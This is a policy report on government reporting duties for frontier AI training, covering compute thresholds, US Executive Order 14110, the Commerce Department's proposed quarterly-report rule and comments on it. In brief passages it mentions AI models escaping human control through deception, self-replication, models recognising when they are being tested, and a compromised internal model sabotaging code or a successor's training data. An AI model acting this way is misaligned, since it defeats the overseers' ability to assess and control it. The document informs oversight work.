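# Government oversight of frontier AI training through reporting and risk assessment

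## Training runs, and what a government might ask to know about them

Government oversight of frontier AI training is an effort to learn about the most capable AI models while developers are still building them, before the public begins to use them. It relies mostly on developers telling an official body that they are training a large model, how they protect it, what harm it might do and what their tests have found. The United States created its first reporting requirement of this kind in October 2023 and withdrew it in January 2025. Three US states and the European Union have since written their own, and the federal government has returned to the subject through voluntary agreements.

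### What developers build

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. The models that qualify change quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-3 as examples from March 2025, and newer models have since surpassed both. Each law therefore has to define which models it covers.

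The model contains a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, a number called its weight. The weights make up nearly all of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Software sets these numbers automatically. In the main stage of training a language model, it gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. The trained model is stored as a file, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model, even without the developer's permission.

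A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters from data. It takes place on a computing cluster, which consists of thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), linked to work on one job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, says that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

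Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that frontier training relies on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so governments need to watch only perhaps five to ten companies. He concedes that the argument weakens if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduce the need for giant clusters. Some of this has happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, decentralised training and distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one) increasingly let less well-resourced groups build powerful systems, although distillation alone cannot advance the frontier because it requires an existing stronger model.

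### From plan to release

A developer first decides how large the model will be and how much data to train it on, and reserves the chips. Staff then collect and filter the data. Pre-training, the long run on those chips, produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond the way users want. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on selected examples, or rewards it for good answers and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning), and alternates this with tests until the results are good enough. The developer then adds filters, tools and an interface, and releases the model, either as an online service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. After release, the developer monitors and updates the model.

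In practice, testing starts while training is still going on, and employees often use a model long before customers can. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI's statement that its researchers used the coding system Codex to debug the training run for Codex releases. The line between one model and the next is also hard to draw, because a developer can repeat post-training many times on the same base model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt the convention that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, and that anything the same developer does to it afterwards is part of the same model.

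### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a quantity of work, like the litres of fuel a ship burns on a voyage, and not a speed. For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network takes two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or four.

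For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This model would exceed a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates a similar figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B.

The formula gives a result close to the reported estimate for a documented run. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, gives a detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, while 6 × N × D gives 6.3 × 10^24. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, training the 400-billion-parameter model above would take 16,000 chips about twelve weeks.

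A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reached. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of smaller models, uses this method. Its larger model needed about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even if every chip had run at peak speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23, far below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the exact share hardly matters for deciding whether the model crosses it.

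Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The convention, which *UberWeb* (2026) follows, is to count only the active parameters when estimating training compute. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the example above. Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token, since the model must first generate the answers on which it will train. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to generate each answer, another to compare it with a reference model, and then the usual training computation, or roughly ten operations per parameter and token instead of six.

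The European Commission wants developers to include in the total, as a rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments whose only benefit was what staff learned. Developers may estimate the total with any method they judge accurate to within 30%.

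Outsiders can only roughly estimate how much compute went into many models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It put only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above 10^26. For many of the others, the developers had published too little to calculate the compute, so Epoch AI inferred it from scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not confidently say that another 22 models were below 10^25 FLOP.

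### What officials cannot see

Outsiders are unsure of the size of even a famous released model, and a model's abilities are harder still to judge before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how, once a model is on the market, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. When only employees use a model, officials have none of this evidence and learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

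A model can cause harm before its release if someone steals its weights. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. A developer at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee, but stopping hostile states would require a higher level.

Using a model inside the company that built it carries its own risks. Companies often keep versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. They may also let a model change code or launch training runs, and Kwon and Casper note that no outside customer would get these permissions. Charnock and colleagues argue that a faulty or compromised model with such access could plant weaknesses in the company's software or corrupt its successor's training data. Both papers base their concerns on what the access makes possible rather than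 on a count of cases. Companies still have a clear incentive to grant it, as Anthropic reported that staff using Mythos Preview became on average four times as productive.

A developer's report to a government can be honest and still be wrong, because developers do not know everything about their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release fail to predict how a model performs in real use. It also finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

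### What a government can ask for

The useful information does not all exist at once.

| Information | What it covers | When it first exists |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of training | Who is training a model, on what scale and when | At planning, before the run starts |
| Security measures | Protection of the weights and the cluster | At planning; the need begins with the first saved weights |
| Risk assessment | What the model might be able to do, and what harm could follow | As a forecast before training; on firmer ground once tests begin |
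| Test results | Measured abilities, and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour | In part during training; in full after post-training |
| Incidents | Theft, loss of control, serious harm, near misses | At any time from training onward, including before release |

Officials most want to know what a model can do, but the information available early on describes what goes into it. Governments have used training compute as a proxy for danger because developers can estimate it in advance, though in 2024 and 2025 people began to dispute how good a proxy it is. Developers can also forecast a model's test scores from the results of smaller models, but these forecasts can be wrong.

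The risks of disclosure depend on what is disclosed. Competitors who learn of a new pre-training run gain valuable information months ahead, and a detailed account of safeguards helps anyone who wants to get around them. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) therefore propose that developers share details of current and upcoming training runs only with government, but share risk assessments and incident reports with government, other developers and independent experts. The government office that receives this information must protect secrets that foreign intelligence services would like to have. It also needs staff who can understand the reports and enough authority to act on them. Kolt and colleagues expect that governments will need considerable time and talent to build such an office.

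### Reporting and licensing

A reporting duty lets a developer proceed once it has given the government the required information, whereas a licensing rule makes it wait for permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and detailed treatment of the choice, distinguishes a licence to release a model widely, as with medicines, from a licence to develop one, as with experimental aircraft, which need a special US certificate before test flights. The argument for licensing development is that a model can be stolen or used internally before a release licence would apply. The paper nonetheless reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and acknowledges that premature rules could lock in poor standards, burden safety research and strengthen the leading companies.

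Reporting can develop into licensing. Belfield sketches a path on which advance notice of a training run later becomes a compulsory risk assessment, and eventually perhaps approval by a regulator, as for rocket launches. He presents this as a sensible progression, but an opponent of licensing could see it as a reason to resist the notice.

Whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary also matters. A developer that ignores a duty set by statute or order can face a penalty. Voluntary commitments can be in place within weeks, but developers can usually drop them just as quickly. In the early years, much of what governments knew came from such commitments. Kolt and colleagues record that leading developers promised to report their systems' capabilities and limits to the US government, and that some promised to give British officials early access to models. In 2025, twelve companies published or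 updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks. At the time, only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

The main instruments since 2023, in order of date:

| Date | Instrument |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | US Commerce Department's proposed rule on quarterly reports |
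| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 |
| September 2025 | US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act |
| June 2026 | US export-control order on two released models |
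| June to August 2026 | Voluntary US government review before release |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies |
| December 2026 | Deadlines under the accord |

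## 2023: the first US duty to report a training run

### Pledges at the White House

In the summer of 2023, no US rule required developers to tell the government that they were training a frontier model. The Biden administration began with voluntary pledges, and on 21 July it brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists their eight pledges. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from outsiders and disloyal employees, publish their systems' capabilities and limits, and share what they learned about managing risks with one another, governments and researchers. The other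 pledges covered reports of security flaws, labels for AI-generated content, research on social harms, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight pledges committed a company to report a training run. The pledge to share information with governments covered safety practices and attempts to get around safeguards, which a company could discuss without mentioning what it was building next.

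The pledges also had no legal force. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, they applied to generative models more powerful than the best then available, so a company didn't have to change its existing products. White House officials conceded that some companies already did part of what they were promising. Most already ran internal red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* describes the joint promise to let outside experts test systems before release as the new element. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, called the agreement "a bridge to where we need to go". The administration announced the same day that it was writing an executive order.

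### The argument for early reports

Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation* in the same month. Some worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and others at universities and policy institutes. According to a note on the first page, a listed author need not agree with every claim. Employees of companies likely to be regulated therefore helped design the proposed rules, and *Frontier AI Regulation* lists capture by industry among the risks of its proposal.

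The paper first explains why a rule that applies only from release can come too late. A model may acquire a dangerous ability during training without anyone noticing, or someone may steal it before release. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. In February 2023, Meta gave access to its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Regulators therefore need what the paper calls visibility into development, which they could get through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits or protection for whistleblowers. As an example of compulsory reporting, the paper cites a 1934 US law that requires listed companies to file financial information every quarter and every year.

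One benefit of such reports is that officials learn of a model at the start of its training run, well before the public sees it. It is less clear how well they can foresee what the model will be able to do. The overall prediction error of language models falls smoothly as developers add compute, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have appeared quite suddenly in several models. Critics argue that these jumps are an artifact of scoring, because steady improvement looks sudden when a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Anderljung and his co-authors reply that all-or-nothing results, such as whether a car crashes, are often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which gradual measure would predict them.

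Officials who are notified that a company has started a very large training run learn who is training and at what scale, but very little about what the model will be able to do. They would need further reports as the run proceeds. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests producing these by testing checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save partway through training.

The argument that reporting costs little depends on where the threshold is set. The paper's example is 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost nearly $100 million or more at the time. A company with that budget can afford to file a report, and universities and small firms would be exempt because they fall below the threshold. This was persuasive in 2023, because 10^26 FLOP was probably more compute than had been used to train any existing model.

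This argument becomes less persuasive over time. As algorithms improve, the same capability takes less compute, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below a fixed threshold. The paper suggests lowering the threshold by formula as models become more efficient, but a lower threshold brings in developers with smaller budgets, for whom the paperwork is a greater burden. A gap also remains if one developer publishes a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold and another trains it further until the total exceeds it. The reports also contain secrets worth stealing, so *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends that officials ask only for what they clearly need, set rules for how long they keep it, and show it to few people.

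The remaining argument is that governments should understand an industry before they legislate for it. Regulators without good information may target the wrong companies or choose rules that don't work. Kolt and colleagues later added that good reports help officials decide what resources they need and which risks a government is best placed to handle. This is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on first settling how dangerous the models are, and even reports that showed little danger would be useful. But officials must be able to interpret the reports, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a regulator with too little expertise may come to depend on the companies it oversees.

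### Which models the order covered

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from developers. It invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law whose application to such reports came into dispute in 2024.

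The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models". Under section 3(k), a model belongs to this class if it meets all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (the data itself supplies the right answers, as when a model predicts the next word);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- people can use it in a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

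The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically across many targets, and escaping human control through deception.

A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards or its weights were published. If a chatbot refused to discuss nerve agents but the underlying model could explain how to make them, the model still counted. The words "could be easily modified" matter particularly for open-weight models, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Section 4.6 ordered a public consultation on the benefits and risks of open weights and a report to the president within 270 days, but it did not restrict publication. The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) applied to companies that developed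 models that met the definition or showed an intent to do so, and its wording does not cover a person who only downloads one.

The definition has an obvious difficulty for a duty that starts before training: nobody can yet measure what an unfinished model can do. Section 4.2(b) dealt with this by using compute. The Secretary of Commerce was to set technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until then these interim thresholds applied:

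| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with networking above 100 Gbit/s |

The order does not explain these figures, though the general threshold matches the example in *Frontier AI Regulation*. By the formula 6 × N × D, a model with one trillion parameters would cross it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would need almost three times as much training to reach it. The threshold was therefore set for the next generation of models. Epoch AI's count for mid-2025 still included only two publicly disclosed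 models above it.

The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (strings such as the letters of DNA or the amino acids of a protein), which fits the order's concern with biological weapons. But a model could exceed this threshold without meeting the definition in section 3(k). For example, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens of genetic sequence would use 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The model would lack the tens of billions of parameters that section 3(k) requires, and it might not be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". Section 4.2(b) applies the interim duty to "any model" above the threshold, so the natural reading is that the developer had to report it anyway.

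The wording is also loose about timing. The thresholds describe a model that "was trained" with a given amount of compute, but the duty also covers planned training, so a developer would have to estimate the total in advance to comply.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) required developers to provide three categories of information "on an ongoing basis", so a single notice at the start of a run would not have been enough.

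Part (A) required a company to report any current or planned activity to train, develop or produce a dual-use foundation model. The company also had to describe the physical security and cybersecurity that protected the training process against sophisticated threats. An intruder who can tamper with that process could plant a hidden flaw in the model without taking a copy.

Part (B) required the company to report who owned the weights, who possessed them, and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor can differ, as when a developer keeps its weights on a cloud provider's machines or shares them with a partner. If the weights were published, the company could still report who owned them, but nobody could list everyone who had a copy.

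Part (C) asked for the results of red-team tests and for the measures the company had taken in response. These tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had 270 days to write it. Before that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on specified dangers:

- whether the model lowers the barrier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
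- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them;
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could replicate or spread itself.

The interim wording covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" but did not require companies to conduct any. A developer that did no testing therefore had no results to report, while thorough testing meant disclosing a great deal, including unflattering results. The White House pledges partly filled this gap because the companies that signed them had promised to test, but other companies had made no such commitment.

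### The cluster threshold

Section 4.2(a)(ii) covered hardware that could be used for training. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and computing power. The duty applied to companies, other organisations and individuals, so a university with a large enough cluster would have had to report it, whatever it used the cluster for.

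The machines had to be in one data centre and "transitively connected" by fast links, meaning that any machine could reach any other, either directly or through a chain of connections. The cluster's theoretical maximum had to reach 10^20 operations per second. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, so reaching the threshold took about 100,000 of them. However, the order did not specify a number format, and many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so the same cluster could fall above or below the threshold depending on which format its owner used.

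How long would such a cluster need to train a model that reached the general threshold?

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 10^6 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. Smaller clusters take longer in proportion:

| Maximum speed of cluster (operations per second) | 10^26 operations at full speed | 10^26 operations at 40% | 10^23 operations at 40% |
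|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 11.6 days | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 5 × 10^19 | 23 days | 58 days | 83 minutes |
| 2 × 10^19 | 58 days | 145 days | 3.5 hours |

A cluster at the threshold could thus train a reportable model in about a month. A cluster with a fifth of that capacity could do it in under five months, a plausible length for a frontier run, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster. Two large sites training the same model could also each stay below the threshold, because the order counted only machines in a single data centre. In both cases the developer would still have had to report the model. The cluster reports were most useful for checking that developers did so. If officials knew of a site capable of a 10^26 run but had received no notice of one, they would know which company to ask.

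### No licence and no veto

Section 4.2(a) left every decision about training and release with the developer. It required no licence or waiting period, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a run, even if red-team results were alarming. It did not require the companies or the government to publish anything. Anderljung and his co-authors had advised much the same restraint for the models of 2023.

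A company had to hand over test results and describe its safeguards, but it did not have to assess how likely its model was to cause harm or how severe that harm could be. The order did not specifically require companies to report thefts or accidents, or set a deadline for doing so, though an honest update on who possessed the weights would have revealed a known theft. Section 4.3 did require the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of using AI in those sectors.

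### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

A developer abroad can train a model on chips rented from an American cloud provider. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) tried to reach such developers through these providers. The sections applied to "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents raw computing power and runs its own software on it.

The providers' reports had a different legal basis from the developers' reports. The White House told Congress that it was acting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The emergency dated from 2015 and concerned cyberattacks, so the providers were to report foreign customers who trained large models with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The interim test was also narrower than the one for developers. A run had to exceed 10^26 operations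 and take place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, so a foreign customer on a smaller cluster was not covered, and there was no lower threshold for biological data.

Unlike the developer duty, this one could not take effect until Commerce had written regulations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs its industrial surveys and export controls, published the proposal on 29 January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined the new training reports with an older plan, from an executive order of January 2021, to make cloud providers verify the identity of all foreign customers. The proposal justified the older plan on the grounds that attackers rent servers briefly and then move on, and that foreign resellers of American cloud services may not record who their customers are.

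The Department of Commerce (2024) gave a provider 15 days to report after a covered transaction occurred or the provider knew of it. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, with address, means of payment and internet addresses. It would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the kind of chip. It would also describe how the weights were protected and list any security breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. The breach list went further than what section 4.2(a) required of American developers.

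In one worked example, an American company that invested in a foreign start-up by giving it cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe that the start-up would use them to train a covered model. In another, a run that began below the technical conditions could become reportable halfway through if the provider learned that the model would meet them. Foreign resellers would have to send the same information to their American supplier, which would have to cut off any reseller that persistently failed to comply. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

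Industry objected strongly. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wrote of "fatal flaws" and predicted harm to users' privacy and to national security itself. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepted the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the measures to be ineffective. Respondents had raised similar doubts in 2021, when the Commerce Department first consulted on customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security records that some thought capable attackers would get past identity checks, and others thought the threat of blocked accounts would send foreign customers to providers in other countries.

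Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the proposal's identity checks despite their limitations, but advised BIS to delay the AI training reports until allies had agreed to complementary rules. The advice makes particular sense for reports on foreign customers, who can avoid a US rule more easily than American developers can. If a foreign customer rents its chips elsewhere, the US government learns nothing and an American company loses the business.

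By March 2025, the Department of Commerce had still not finalized the rule, and President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, including its instruction to collect training reports from cloud providers. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate regulation on the export of advanced chips and models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that after the rescission, no US export control would restrict the rental of computing power through the cloud.

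## 2024: the proposed rule for quarterly reports, and the dispute over its legal basis

### The January survey

The duty on American developers took effect sooner than the plan for cloud providers because the Commerce Department could use a power it already had. BIS regularly surveys industries important to national defense, under regulations based on the Defense Production Act. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* cites the semiconductor industry as a recent example. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Biden's order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models.

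Describing the survey at a Stanford University event, Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo said companies had "to share with us every time they train a new large language model" and to hand over their safety data for review (*AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*). She told Shepardson (2024), a Reuters reporter, that they would have 30 days to respond and that a refusal would be "a red flag". Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, went further, saying that regulators wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Mintz, *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones*, 2024). But neither the survey nor the order let officials block the release of a model that had done badly in safety tests.

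In October 2024 the Department of Commerce said that companies had reported their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. It described these companies only as developers of the most powerful systems. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish survey answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense, so the public record does not show who replied or whether anyone refused.

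Some of the survey's questions can be inferred from a letter in which a trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), later asked BIS to change them. The letter, *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), indicates that the survey asked for scores on general benchmarks, and about pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA thought the questions on pauses focused on the wrong issue, since what usually matters is whether a company has put the right safeguards in place. It also said that outside evaluators can rarely judge whether a model is fit for release.

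Little is known about how officials used the survey answers. The only clear use was as a baseline for the permanent system that BIS proposed that autumn. Under that proposal, companies that had completed the survey would report only what had changed.

### Who would have to report

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* explains that under the existing survey regulations, no one had to report to BIS until it sent them a survey. Under the proposal, developers would have to report every quarter without waiting for a survey.

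The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. An American working in London would count, as would a French engineer in San Francisco. The definition of a company could include universities and research centres.

A covered person had to notify BIS if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

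- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and networking above 300 Gbit/s.

BIS took the operation counts from the order but raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Under the proposed rule, a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, and owners were to ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros. The rule still did not specify a number format. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, to a separate survey.

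The training trigger covered "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whether or not the developer thought the model was dangerous. Developers still had to decide what counted as one run. The proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, but did not say whether to add together the compute of successive stages. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) found the definition unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities.

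### A year of filings

Under the proposed rule, companies would email notices to BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the next six months. The notice could be short, but BIS would reply with questions on four topics. Three repeated the categories in Biden's order (training, model weights and red-team results, with the safeguards for each). The fourth was other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS presented this topic as part of the order's list, although it was not, and it would let officials ask about almost anything.

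Suppose that the rule is in force and an American developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Its cluster has a maximum of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, half the reportable size, and runs at 40% of that, so training takes about 116 days. With invented dates for BIS's replies, the year could go like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | First notice, covering plans up to 15 July, including a run starting on 1 May |
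| 24 January | BIS sends its questions |
| 23 February | Answers due (30 days) |
| 3 March | BIS finds the account of weight security incomplete |
| 17 March | Corrected answers due (14 days) |
| 20 March | BIS asks for a clarification |
| 27 March | Reply due (7 days, unless the developer gets an extension) |
| 15 April | Second notice, covering plans up to 15 October; another round of questions follows |
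| 1 May to 25 August | The training run |
| 15 July | Third notice and another round of questions |
| September | Red-team tests of the finished model |
| 1 October | Public release |
| 15 October | Fourth notice |
| 22 October | BIS asks for the September test results |
| 21 November | Answers due |

BIS learns of the run three and a half months before it starts, as the order was meant to ensure. But BIS may receive the results of the final tests seven weeks after the public starts using the model, because no rule ties the release date to the filing dates. Officials might get earlier results in the summer round if the developer tested the model during training.

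If the developer then stopped large-scale training, it would still have to confirm every quarter that it had nothing to report, until it had done so seven times in a row. A developer that ignored the rule could face a demand for the information or criminal prosecution, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

### Burden and frequency

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It also estimated that the general training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which divided among 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarter.

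The trade associations said BIS's estimate of the hours needed to report was far too low. CCIA and SIIA cited their members' experience. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reported the same from a survey of Chamber members. The Chamber said a report would require work from the people who run the clusters, build and test the models, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice. It treated BIS's figure of 333 hours per company as a maximum, but the figure is an average. If only five companies had to file, the same total would mean an average of 1,000 hours each.

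None of the three letters included its own estimate. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees, and a single training run above the threshold cost on the order of $100 million. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy group that supported the rule, called the costs minimal compared with the cost of building the models. That seems right for the companies BIS had in mind. The trade associations had a better case against repeated reporting, because the draft did not make clear whether a company had to report the same cluster every quarter. CCIA suggested that a simple confirmation should be enough when nothing had changed.

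The Chamber wanted annual reports. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports every six months, and CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. Because each report would cover plans for the next six months, an annual schedule would give BIS no warning of runs planned for the second half of the year. Reports every six months would include those runs if the company had already planned them when it reported.

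The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought that even quarterly reports needed a supplement, because a company could decide on a large run the day after filing. On a cluster at the reporting threshold, a run of 10^26 operations takes about a month, so a run chosen on 16 April and started on 1 May could finish six weeks before the July notice. MIRI proposed that companies report such decisions promptly, for example within one business week, and that BIS shorten the reporting interval if training runs became shorter. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Chaudhry (2024) asked that companies report unexpected dangerous abilities within one week of discovering them. Both proposals would have added little work in quarters without such events.

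### Secrets, test data and open models

Supporters and critics of the rule agreed that email was a poor way to send such information. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment offers little protection if the password arrives in the same inbox, because an intruder would have both. It preferred an isolated system with strict access controls. The Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform.

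BIS promised to treat all answers as confidential business information under the Defense Production Act. The trade associations also wanted it to state that nobody could obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. MIRI suggested several levels of secrecy. Details of new training methods, the location of weights and security arrangements would get the strongest protection, while test results could go to other agencies with the expertise to read them, such as the AI Safety Institute at NIST. A single level of secrecy might prevent leaks better, but it could leave the results with BIS, an export-control bureau that had few people to interpret them.

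The commenters disagreed more sharply about how much data BIS should collect. SIIA argued that too much data would obscure the important information and asked BIS to limit its questions to national defense. Chaudhry asked for raw red-team data, the unusual results that companies may discard as one-off, and anonymous profiles of the testers, including any financial ties to the developer. The argument for raw data is that an average can hide the one answer in a thousand that would help someone build a biological weapon. Chaudhry also asked for a confidential channel for employees to correct misleading company reports, and a registry of large collections of chips so that officials could compare what developers said with the hardware they had.

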